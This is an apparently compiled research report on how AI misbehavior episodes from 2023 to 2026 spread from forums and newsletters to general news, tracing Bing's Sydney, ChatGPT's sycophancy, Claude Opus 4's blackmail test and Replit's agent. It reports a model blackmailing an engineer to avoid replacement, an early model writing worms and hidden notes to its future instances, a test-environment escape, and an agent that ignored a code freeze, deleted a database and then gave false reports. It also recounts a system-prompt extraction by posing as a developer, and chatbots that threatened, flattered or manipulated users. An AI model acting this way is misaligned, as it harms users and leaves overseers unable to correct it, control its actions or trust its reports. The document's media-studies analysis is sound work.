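# Where AI misbehavior is reported: general news, trade press and specialist channels, 2023 to 2026

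## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

AI systems sometimes act against the intentions of the people who make or use them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot did so in a conversation with a reporter in February 2023, The New York Times put the story on its front page. Microsoft's chief technology officer later described it as one of the most-read stories in the paper's history, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Many people who follow AI say that by 2025 such stories had moved to technology sites, newsletters, threads on X and AI safety forums, where the public and lawmakers seldom saw them.

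The migration claim concerns misbehavior episodes, meaning publicly reported cases of an AI system acting against its makers' or users' intentions, in ordinary use or in a test. Examples include a chatbot threatening a customer and a model cheating in a safety evaluation. The definition excludes warnings about what AI might do and stories about jobs or copyright, though these compete for the same editors' attention.

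### Three statements in one claim

The migration claim contains three statements, and each can be true or false whatever becomes of the others:

- General news outlets covered misbehavior less in 2025 than they did in 2023.
- As a result, the public and policymakers learned less about it.
- Specialists kept following the same kinds of events closely.

In the claim about coverage, "less" could mean fewer reports (volume) or a smaller proportion of all AI news (share). If a newspaper prints 10 misbehavior stories among 200 AI stories in one year and 20 among 1,000 two years later, volume doubles while share falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. Someone who reads only the AI stories would feel that the subject was becoming rarer, even though a reader of the whole paper would see it twice as often.

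The words "as a result" are the doubtful part of the statement about learning. Audiences have been leaving general outlets for reasons that have little to do with how those outlets cover AI. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that, across 48 markets, use of television news has fallen by 13 percentage points since 2020 and use of news organizations' own sites and apps by 12. A quarter of respondents are now casual or passive news users, who typically take in news once a week and have little or no interest in it, up from 16 percent in 2021. The public could therefore hear less about AI misbehavior even if newspapers print as much about it as ever. Policymakers are a separate case because they have staff and briefings, and an aide who reads newsletters may know of an episode that no newspaper covered.

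Without the statement about specialists, the claim would describe a general loss of interest, not a migration. Specialists were covering the subject from the start. In *AI #1*, a newsletter issue from February 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz abridged a list of Bing's worrying behaviors from LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a main subject. The general press covered the same story. If the migration claim is right, newspapers dropped a subject that they and specialists had both covered.

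### Kinds of outlet

A general news outlet is a newspaper, broadcaster, wire service or news site for a broad audience, such as The New York Times or the BBC. The trade press writes for people who work in technology, security or business. A specialist channel is a newsletter, blog, forum or social media account followed mostly by people who already have a strong interest in AI.

The categories of outlet overlap. General outlets run technology desks and publish newsletters and podcasts. The New York Times launched the podcast Hard Fork in 2022, hosted by Kevin Roose, the columnist who later had the Bing conversation, and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Publishers also syndicate, so a trade site's report can appear word for word on a general news site. Television is also hard to classify. When the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University,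 measured coverage of ChatGPT for CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* in May 2023, business channels were well ahead of cable news, with CNBC in front. According to the migration claim, general coverage was at its high point then, but a good part of the airtime went to an audience of investors.

Social media is even harder to classify. In September 2026, a warning from an employee of the AI developer Anthropic that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). One person can account for several views, but few front pages come near that figure. Specialists also pick up stories from news sites. Later that month, two newsletter posts, Marcus's *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) and Parekh's *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), focused on the same Axios scoop.

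The workable rule is to sort outlets by the audience they serve and to treat exposure, meaning whether a person saw or heard of an episode at all, as a separate question. The event to look for in each case is the pick-up, the first report by a general news outlet of a story that began elsewhere. Quality of coverage is also a separate question. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in 2024, in a remark quoted by Freethink, that great technology journalism "tends to appear in specialist publications that cater to tech-savvy audiences". Lee was complaining about shallow reporting in general outlets, which could still report a great deal.

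### How a story gets from one kind of outlet to another

Communication researchers have studied for decades why some stories reach the public and others don't. The oldest idea is the psychologist Kurt Lewin's concept of gatekeeping, in which news travels along channels and somebody at certain points decides whether it goes further. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a reprint of a 1950 paper, tested the idea on one man, "Mr. Gates", who chose the national and international news for a Midwestern morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates kept every wire dispatch he rejected and wrote his reasons on them at the end of each night.

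In one week, Mr. Gates received about 12,000 column inches of copy and printed 1,297. White tabulated roughly 1,330 reasons for rejecting stories, and 640 of them were a lack of space or the lateness of the hour. Mr. Gates noted on 54 dispatches that there was already too much on the subject, and he rejected others as uninteresting, dull or vague. He used about 31 percent of the science copy he received and 7 percent of the human interest copy. Crowding and taste both kept stories out, and someone who saw only the printed paper could not have told which had excluded a given story. One editor's week is weak evidence about newsrooms today, and websites don't have a fixed number of columns to fill, but reporters' time and space at the top of a home page are still limited.

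Editors also watch one another. When the subjects one outlet covers affect what another covers, researchers call it intermedia agenda setting. Vliegenthart and Walgrave's *The Contingency of Intermedia Agenda Setting* (2008) gives several reasons for it. Journalists have little contact with their audience and take cues about importance from other outlets. A rival that copies a story confirms the first editor's judgment. And an outlet that lacks a story doing well elsewhere is at a disadvantage against its competitors.

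Vliegenthart and Walgrave measured the effect using 180,265 news items from nine Belgian newspapers and television channels, published or broadcast between 1993 and 2000. For all nine, a one-day lag gave the best predictions, and the fit worsened quickly at longer lags. Newspapers influenced television more than television influenced newspapers, and the strength of the influence varied with the type of issue. Among the earlier studies they list, a 1991 study by Mathes and Pfetsch found that issues passed from the alternative press into traditional newspapers, which is the nearest older parallel to a newsletter story reaching The New York Times.

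This research concerns broad issues in the years before social media, and news of a single AI incident may spread differently. Still, it suggests that outlets usually pick up a story quickly or not at all. It also suggests that other outlets follow a leading paper's coverage, in which case a few editors' decisions could explain much of why one episode in 2023 became famous and another in 2025 stayed obscure.

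Incidental exposure, the last of the three ideas, means coming across news one did not look for, such as a headline seen on the way to the weather forecast. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,560 American adults in December 2025, 49 percent said they mostly got news because they happened to come across it, up from 39 percent in 2019, as Toff (2026) reports in *What types of news do Americans seek out or happen to come across?* The figure was 73 percent among adults under 30 and 26 percent among those 65 and over, according to the Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults under 30 usually come across news*.

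People come across some kinds of news by chance much more often than others. In the survey, 64 percent of adults mostly happened upon opinions about the news, and 66 percent mostly happened upon funny posts. Only 31 percent came across in-depth pieces that way, while 58 percent went looking for them. Long newsletters and forum posts are in-depth pieces almost by definition. If misbehavior stories did appear only there, the people most likely to miss them would be those who rely on chance for their news, a young and growing group. They can still come across a chatbot's absurd remark in a funny post.

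### Other explanations for the same impression

People who follow AI may have noticed a real change but misidentified it. At least three other developments could have given them the impression that misbehavior stories had moved.

**Growth.** AI news may have grown so fast that each misbehavior story became a smaller part of it. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, most of which found a strong increase in AI reporting. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, attributes a surge in incidents to wider deployment and use. If this explanation is right, general outlets would publish as many misbehavior reports as before, or more, but those reports would make up a smaller share of AI news, and each story would get less follow-up before the next one displaced it. At first sight, OECD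 figures fit this explanation, since reports rise while their share slips or holds.

**Sorting.** Editors may accept some types of episode as readily as ever and reject others, as they did in 2023. Some examples in the August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* seem to fit the migration claim. JadePuffer, an automated ransomware attacker, never got beyond "a handful of niche cyber outlets", and Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model's escapes from a test environment deep in a 244-page system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. But the essay also notes that a Chinese state hacking campaign using Anthropic's Claude made front pages in November 2025. Some of these cases are misuse by attackers more than misbehavior by a model, but the contrast in coverage is still useful. The essayist suspects that presentation made much of the difference, because the AI companies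 themselves announced the cases that got wide coverage and stressed that they mattered.

Research on sources makes that suspicion plausible. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Nielsen cites a study of British coverage from 2018 in which nearly 60 percent of articles were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements. An episode that a company announces would then be much more likely to get coverage than one that an outside researcher posts on a forum. If sorting is the explanation, the chance of a pick-up should differ sharply between types of episode in any one year, but hardly change between 2023 and 2025 for episodes of the same type.

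Specialist channels may have multiplied while general coverage stayed the same (**addition**). Someone who now subscribes to five AI newsletters sees many more episodes than in 2023, notices that newspapers carry few of them, and concludes that newspapers have cut their coverage. A Reuters Institute finding offers some support: most people who get news from online creators also use traditional media, and use more of it than the average respondent, while only 3 percent rely on creators alone. Those creators cover every subject, so this is only weak evidence about AI newsletters. If addition is the explanation, most stories that appeared only in specialist channels in 2025 would have gone unreported in 2023.

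| Explanation | Volume in general outlets | Share of AI news | Pick-up of similar episodes, 2025 against 2023 | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | Falls | Falls | Rarer across all types | Falls |
| Growth | Holds or rises | Falls | As common, with less follow-up | Lower for each episode, though not for misbehavior as a whole |
| Sorting | Depends on which types occur | Depends on which types occur | Unchanged within a type | High for some types, very low for others |
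| Addition | Holds | Holds | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Migration and growth would both produce a falling share, so telling them apart requires data on volume. Testing for sorting requires comparing similar episodes, such as a chatbot's strange conversation in 2023 and another in 2025, because a change in the mix of episodes could look like migration. Several of these explanations may hold at once, and audience drift could lower exposure under any of them.

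Duration also matters, because a one-year departure is a smaller change than a permanent one. In September 2026 Axios described "X and now mainstream media" as full of horror stories about AI. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complained that the press had spent weeks on false tales of imminent doom. Much of what Bode objected to was predictions rather than misbehavior, but both accounts suggest that the press was still interested in dangerous AI. Coverage on that scale is consistent with a dip in 2025 but makes a lasting migration hard to defend.

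### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories follow an episode from the first post to the first general report. They can show when a general outlet picked up the story, and often who caused the pick-up. They cannot establish what was typical, because researchers choose cases they have heard of and are least likely to have heard of episodes that no general outlet picked up.

Counts of coverage measure volume and share directly, but their results depend on which outlets the researchers include and how they define AI news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) drew on 12,385 articles from 105 news domains in six countries, though nearly two thirds of the articles came from the United States. Its search terms included "driverless car", "facial recognition" and "virtual reality". Misbehavior will make up a smaller share of so broad a field than of chatbot news alone,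 and that share can change for reasons unrelated to misbehavior.

Incident databases, the public collections of reported AI harms and near-harms, are partly circular as evidence of press coverage. Volunteers and editors submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) finds incidents automatically in world news. Both rely mostly on news reports, so their totals would fall if the press stopped covering misbehavior, even if AI systems misbehaved as often as before. Newsletters, forums and posts on X are a useful check because they record misbehavior that general outlets could have covered but did not.

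Surveys and focus groups are the only direct evidence of the public's exposure to these stories, but people forget, and a respondent may recall a story about a rogue chatbot without knowing which one. For policymakers, the sources are letters, hearings and bills. A letter that mentions an episode shows that its signatories knew of it by that date, but it shows how they learned of it only if they cite an article or name an informant.

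## The Bing chatbot in February 2023: how a specialist story became national news

The migration claim starts with the Bing episode, which dated posts and articles document almost day by day. The story reached The New York Times on its tenth day in public. Before that, the people discussing it were mostly Reddit users, forum members and a programmer with a blog.

### From Reddit to a million visitors

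On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft (2023) called the product a copilot for the web in its launch post and released it as a limited preview with a waiting list. OnMSFT, a site that covers Microsoft, reported more than one million sign-ups in the first 48 hours.

Within two days, users had got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, which included its code name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did this by telling it he was a developer at OpenAI. The Associated Press ran an article about glitches in AI search engines on February 9, and Business Insider reported the code name on February 10. On February 14, Microsoft confirmed to The Verge, a technology site, that the leaked rules were genuine.

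The conversations that made Bing notorious were posted by Reddit users. In one, from about February 12, a user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and offered the user a button to admit being wrong and apologize. In another, a user asked it to recall an earlier conversation, which it could not do, and it lamented its lost memories at length. By the evening of February 14, members of the forum MetaFilter were discussing the second exchange in *Watch an AI have an identity crisis* (2023). The same day, Fortune (2023) reported on the Avatar argument and other chats from social media. Fortune writes for business readers, so its article falls between trade press and general news.

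On February 15 the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected the earlier reports for people who had missed them. The post included checks by Dmitri Brereton, who had found invented financial figures in Microsoft's launch demonstration, and a new exchange in which von Hagen asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him. The chatbot called him a potential threat and wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison used as a title. Willison was still on the waiting list and had not had any of these conversations himself.

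The post spent a full day at the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and Elon Musk linked to it on Twitter. Two days later Willison (2023), in *Analytics*, counted 959,000 unique visitors. About 721,000 had come from Twitter, where Musk's tweet had 30.4 million views, and 49,500 from Hacker News. If most of the Twitter visitors followed Musk's link, as Willison assumed, it brought in roughly three quarters of the readers, while Hacker News brought in about 5 percent. The post was on a personal blog, but its total later passed a million visitors, which is more than a specialist audience.

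The story then reached television on February 18, when Natasha Zouves of the cable channel NewsNation interviewed Willison live for five minutes, partly because the two had met on a journalism fellowship at Stanford. According to the transcript in Willison (2023), *I talked about Bing and tried to explain language models*, Zouves mistakenly introduced him as the person the chatbot had threatened, and he had to explain that the conversation was von Hagen's. When she asked whether viewers should worry, Willison said that the chatbot could not steal nuclear secrets, and that the danger was that it might talk people into doing something bad.

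### The Times column

Kevin Roose had his two-hour conversation with the chatbot on the evening of February 14, the day before Willison's post appeared, so his Times column was not prompted by that post. He acknowledged earlier testers who had argued with the chatbot or received threats from it. His own conversation gave the Times a new example of behavior that users had been posting about for days.

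The column appeared on Thursday, February 16, with a full transcript. Roose had asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The replies expressed a wish to be free and alive and included a list of destructive acts, which a safety filter then deleted. About an hour in, they shifted to declarations of love and claims that Roose was unhappy in his marriage. He wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterward.

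A forum user who watched the Times website that day found the column near the top in the morning, with only political news above it. From about 2 p.m. it was fifth, and three of the four articles above it were about politics. This is one person's log of a few hours, on a day when the order of the page was changing more than usual, but it shows the column among the paper's main stories well into the afternoon.

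Other outlets picked up the column within hours. *Tech Columnist Has Trouble Sleeping After 'Chat' With Bing* (Johnson, 2023) summarized it at 11:17 a.m. Central time for Newser, a news summary site. GeekWire, a technology news site, covered it the same day. The Associated Press had its own long session with the chatbot, and its reporter, Matt O'Brien, wrote that Microsoft had declined further comment, "but Bing itself agreed to comment", a line Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. By February 18, Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public, Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune.

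The story continued on podcasts and public radio. Roose retold it on *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*, an episode of The New York Times' podcast The Daily, and said that "something is not right". On February 21 he was a guest on a podcast from The Ringer (2023), a sports and culture site, whose host expected AI to be one of the decade's most important stories. On public radio, GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), from March 2, described the insults O'Brien had received, including comparisons to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

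Microsoft reacted almost as fast as the press. On the night of February 15, hours before the column appeared, it published *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week in which it blamed the odd replies on sessions of 15 or more questions. On February 17 it capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one answer. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the caps to the run of incidents involving researchers and journalists. The caps came about five days after the Avatar argument, and Microsoft loosened them the following week.

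### Why general outlets took it up

The Bing story first spread through Reddit, forums, a blog and Twitter. According to the migration claim, such stories now go no further than these channels. Any difference between 2023 and 2025 would therefore have to be in how often national news outlets picked them up.

Even Bing's misbehavior did not automatically become national news. In *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), Willison described a complaint posted on Microsoft's public support forum on November 23, 2022, when the company was quietly testing the chatbot in India. The user had received replies similar to those that shocked people in February, including one saying that trying to reach the chatbot's creator was futile. Willison guessed that nobody on the relevant team ever saw the thread because it was so hard to make sense of. The press reported on it only after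 the February stories. Since the chatbot behaved much the same on both dates, the difference in coverage must be due to the circumstances.

By February, the new Bing had a famous owner and was part of a story editors were already following. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users, business television was covering it heavily, and Microsoft had presented Bing as a challenge to Google. Editors did not have to explain what a search engine was, or why readers might find it funny that one had argued with a user about what year it was.

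Access mattered at least as much, because reporters were in the free test and could look for the behavior themselves. The Associated Press, The Verge, NPR and the Times all had strange conversations of their own, so they did not have to rely on screenshots from strangers, as forum stories usually do. Willison had wondered whether the Avatar argument was a prank, and decided it was real because it fitted the other examples and the user's comment history looked ordinary. Roose did not need such inferences because he had the complete log, which the Times could print. Reporters who hear about a test inside an AI company's laboratory usually find it much harder to verify what happened.

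The column was also easier to retell than a list of errors because it centered on a person, a married man who had just had Valentine's Day dinner with his wife and then spent much of an hour failing to steer a chatbot off the subject of love. Only a week earlier, Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favorite search engine, and the trade journalist Paul Thurrott mocked his public reversal in *Liar*. Podcasts could invite Roose as a guest, and NewsNation could put the love messages on the screen.

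### The charge that Roose provoked it

Critics, including several of the specialists who cared most about the subject, immediately objected to the Times story. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz treated the transcript as an example of how reporters draw material from a source. Roose introduced the shadow self. When the filter removed the chatbot's list of destructive acts, he asked for it again as a hypothetical. When the replies turned hostile, he went back to friendly questions, then asked for a secret, which prompted the declaration of love. Mowshowitz credited the Times for publishing the full transcript, whereas the Associated Press had only described its conversation. Mike Solana made a similar case in Pirate Wires (2023), calling the story authentic but dishonestly framed, and the most notable piece of AI hysteria to date.

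Other critics thought provocation was the lesser problem. Paris Marx, who writes about the technology industry, mocked the coverage with an invented interview and argued that frightening stories help Microsoft and Google by making their products look more powerful than they are. Marx quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought Roose's description of a conversation with the chatbot was as silly as writing "my calculator played math games with me for two hours". Sean McGregor (2023) offered a calmer version of the criticism in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, a post on the AI Incident Database blog that explained the transcript by analogy with improvised theater.

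Roose had conceded in the column that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. Microsoft likewise told users that such replies took a lot of prompting and that "most of you won't run into it".

The best evidence comes from the users' own posts. In the memory conversation, the distress began with the chatbot's third reply, after the user had said only that a box on the screen was empty. The Avatar argument started from a question about film times, and the excerpts Willison published contain about a dozen questions and remarks from the user, fewer than the 15 that Microsoft cited. The threat to von Hagen is a less clear example, because he had published the chatbot's instructions and then asked whether it valued its rules above not harming him. GBH reported that many members of the test group, including NPR, had strange experiences. Solana pointed out that some of the screenshots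 could not be corroborated, but Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, acknowledged the underlying fault to Willison. He said that rude or strange messages over several turns could confuse the model about who had said what, so that it predicted the user's next message instead of replying.

The critics were probably right that Roose steered the chatbot toward the love scene and that the coverage made too much of it, but they did not show that he invented the misbehavior. Their criticism also complicates the migration claim, because some of the attention in 2023 went to a dramatic scene more than to information about a fault. If later stories got less of that kind of attention, the public did not necessarily learn less from them.

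### A poor baseline

The conditions that made the Bing episode easy to cover also make it a poor standard for judging coverage of other episodes. People remember it because it was unusually big, and then measure later cases against it. Suppose general outlets turn one misbehavior episode in fifty into a national story every year. Anyone who compared the famous 2023 episode with a typical one from 2025 would wrongly conclude that coverage had collapsed, although the rate had not changed. A typical earlier episode may look more like the support thread of November 2022, which got no coverage for three months.

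Bing's novelty also makes it hard to compare with later cases. It gave a mass audience its first experience of a chatbot that threatened and courted its users. In February 2024 users found prompts that made the same product, by then called Copilot, threaten them, and news outlets reported that too. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately bypassed its safety filters. Even if such repeats got less space, the reason could be that editors had seen the story before, and that would have happened without any migration of coverage.

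The Bing story also cannot show how often specialist stories became national news in early 2023, because the posts that no reporter followed up left few traces. The fairest 2025 comparisons with Bing are cases where a well-known company had released the system and reporters could try it themselves. If general outlets ignored such cases, that would support the migration claim much more than if they ignored a laboratory test that no reporter could repeat.

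## Four episodes of 2025 traced from first post to general news

This section traces four of the best-known AI misbehavior episodes of 2025 to check whether such stories had left general news outlets by then. All four broke between April and July. ChatGPT began flattering its users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had attempted blackmail in a test. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments. A coding agent made by Replit, a software platform, deleted a customer's database.

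Each episode's entry lists the first public source, the first trade press report, the first general news report, and the number of days between the public source and the general news report. It also lists the form of the coverage and roughly how long it lasted. Business publications such as Fortune count as trade press here.

The gaps in days are estimates. A gap would be shorter if there was an earlier general news report, and longer if there was an earlier post. The evidence is weakest on placement. News sites file articles under sections, but a web page seldom shows whether the story also ran on the front page of the printed paper or was read on air by a broadcaster. There is no firm evidence that any of the four episodes made a front page or national television.

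### ChatGPT's flattery, April

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot praise and agree with users even when they described delusions or reckless plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

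On April 25, as soon as the rollout was complete, a user on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). The trade press followed a day later with The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). It began as a short item about the update and included Altman's admission that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. The site added to the article on April 28, 29 and 30 as the story grew.

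*Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported the complaints in Fortune's technology section on the morning of Tuesday, April 29. The earliest dated report in a general outlet is *ChatGPT cancels latest update after it became ‘dangerously sycophantic’* (Griffin, 2025), which the British newspaper The Independent ran the next day, also as a technology story. CNN's *OpenAI pulls ‘annoying’ and ‘sycophantic’ ChatGPT version* (Stewart, Linford and Ronald) has no date but mentions the withdrawal that OpenAI announced on Tuesday. A local television station's website carried the CNN article under business and consumer news.

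The emphasis of the coverage changed as the story spread. Fortune described an irritating product. The Independent reported that the chatbot had encouraged people to stop important medical treatment, and CNN quoted its reply, "I am so proud of you," to a user who had given up medication.

The five-day gap is counted from the April 25 update. On April 22, Crouse (2025) had reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, for the trade site eWeek, that an earlier update of March 27 made ChatGPT fawn on its users. Crouse drew on reporting by Ars Technica, another technology site, and on Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. Counted from the March update, the story took about five weeks to reach a general outlet, and for most of that time only Reddit users and trade readers were following it. The Bing story had a similar early stage, the support thread of November 2022 that went unnoticed.

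Specialists also helped spread the story. On April 30 Willison (2025) called it "a big story" and said several journalists who wanted to write about it had already contacted him. On May 6 the general news site Semafor ran a short item, *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), which cited Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had covered Bing, for the argument that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement".

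The first wave of coverage lasted just under two weeks, but the subject came back in a more serious form. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill wrote about people whom chatbots had led into conspiracy theories, and discussed the article on the Washington radio station WTOP (*Have chatbots sent you down a rabbit hole?*). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explained the April episode to readers interested in policy. In November, seven months after the update, the Times published a long investigation, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). It traced the trouble to March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

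### Claude's blackmail test, May

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company and showed it emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic published this result in its 120-page *System Card* (2025), released with the model on Thursday, May 22.

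Anthropic reported this behavior itself, so no user had to discover it and no reporter had to authenticate a screenshot. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) appeared the next day, a Friday. At Anthropic's developer conference on launch day, Axios reporters had questioned Jan Leike, who leads the company's safety work, about the behavior. Fortune published *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) at 11:15 a.m. Eastern time that same Friday. Technology sites may have covered the story sooner, but no earlier trade report with a date has turned up.

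Specialist readers got to parts of the document after the general press did. Willison (2025) recommended the system card's "particularly spicy notes" on May 25, two days after the Axios report. The Bing story traveled in the opposite order, and this episode doesn't fit the view that such news begins and ends among enthusiasts.

Headlines focused on one part of a long document, the blackmail, which involved an engineer, an affair and a threat, much as headlines about Bing had focused on its declaration of love. Axios also reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had seen an early version try to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future instances of itself, and had advised Anthropic not to release that version. A safety researcher might well find this behavior more worrying than the blackmail.

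Reports differed in how they presented the context. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explained that the behavior occurred when the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that it strongly preferred ethical means when it had more options. KTVU, a San Francisco Bay Area television station, carried a Fox Business report on its site under the title *AI system resorts to blackmail when developers try to replace it*. That report opened by saying that the model "isn't afraid to use" its ability to blackmail developers, and described the test setting later in the piece.

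Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a Fortune newsletter of May 27, worried that such headlines would frighten the public and punish Anthropic for its openness. Goldman quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued that the people who need this information are those who track the technology closely, "a minority in the world". On that view, it would do little harm if system cards reached only specialists, though in this case they reached a wider audience.

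The story kept returning to the news, at least twice after new information from Anthropic. On June 23, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) covered a follow-up study in which Anthropic found similar behavior in other companies' models. On June 29, the news agency AFP used the test to open a general feature, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025). Nearly a year after the original report, the British broadcaster GB News ran *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (Siddell, 2026) because Anthropic had attributed the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil.

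### Grok's antisemitic posts, July

On July 8, Grok replied to X users with antisemitic remarks and praise for Adolf Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and later blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

The evidence was public from the start because Grok posts its replies on X. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025), from a British site for LGBT readers, reproduced one of the X posts that drew attention to the replies that day. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* brought the story to technology readers on July 8 or 9 and included xAI's first statement.

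Business and general outlets were just as fast. Bloomberg Government, a subscription service for people who follow government, published *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) at 9:08 p.m. Washington time on July 8, according to its time stamp. Semafor sent *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) to readers of a general newsletter early the next morning. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, published Burke's *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (2025) on July 9, with material from the agencies Reuters and dpa.

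From there the story reached outlets that don't specialize in AI. Fox 7 Austin, a local television station, ran *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X* on its site. The fact-checking organization PolitiFact published *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) on July 10, and KOST 103.5, a Los Angeles radio station, reported the apology on July 13. People who come across news by chance are much more likely to see an item on a radio station's site than a system card.

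Politics had a lot to do with this speed. Musk was one of the most closely watched people in the United States, and Fox 7 Austin linked to its coverage of his proposed political party midway through its article. Semafor reported that Grok had also threatened the Turkish president and insulted the Polish one, and that one of the antisemitic posts was about the deaths of children in the Texas floods. An editor could run the story as politics, foreign news or a scandal about Musk without any interest in how language models work. Dated reports cover six days, though the story may have lasted longer.

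### Replit's deleted database, July

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then produced false reports and indicated that the data could not be recovered, but Replit recovered it.

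The first public source is Lemkin's July 18 post on X, which The Stack, a technology site, reproduced. Lemkin had been describing the experiment in public since a July 12 blog post, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). "Vibe coding" means writing software by telling an AI model in plain language what to build. Tom's Hardware also covered the deletion. The exact dates and order of these three trade reports are unclear.

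Fortune (2025) reported the story on July 23, as did California Insider, a small general news site, in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025). On July 26 SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, presented it as news about a local company, relying on the computer magazine PCMag. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university blog, quotes an interview that Replit's chief executive gave about the incident. This trail includes no report by a national newspaper or broadcaster, though one may exist. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports of the incident.

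The Replit story was as quotable as Bing's. Lemkin's screenshots showed the agent describing its own "catastrophic failure of judgment" and writing that it had "panicked". The story was also about a machine that disobeyed and then hid what it had done. But readers could not easily imagine being the victim. California Insider had to explain what a code freeze was, while coverage of flattery and antisemitism needed no such definitions. Because Replit restored the data, the harm was also brief and limited to one entrepreneur.

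### The four paths side by side

| Episode | First public source | First trade or business report | First general report | Days to general report | Form of coverage | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | User's post on X and Altman's reply, April 25 (The Star) | The Decoder, April 26; Crouse on the earlier update, April 22 | Griffin in The Independent, April 30; CNN possibly a day earlier | 5 | Technology and business sections, short newsletter item, later a radio interview and a long investigation; front page unknown | Almost two weeks, with major reporting up to 7 months later |
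| Claude's blackmail test | Anthropic's system card, May 22 | Nolan in Fortune, May 23; earlier trade report not found | Axios, May 23 | 1 | News sites, news agency feature, television stations' websites; front page and airtime unknown | About 5 weeks, then again in May 2026 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's own posts on X, July 8 | Bloomberg Government, evening of July 8; Engadget, July 8 or 9 | Semafor and Burke for Deutsche Welle, July 9 | 1 | News agencies, newsletter item, fact-check, television and radio stations' websites; front page and airtime unknown | At least 6 days |
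| Replit's deleted database | Lemkin's post on X, July 18 | Fortune, July 23; The Register, The Stack and Tom's Hardware on unknown days | Athrappully in California Insider, July 23 | 5 | Trade and business sites, one small general site, one local site; no broadcast or front page found | About 8 days |

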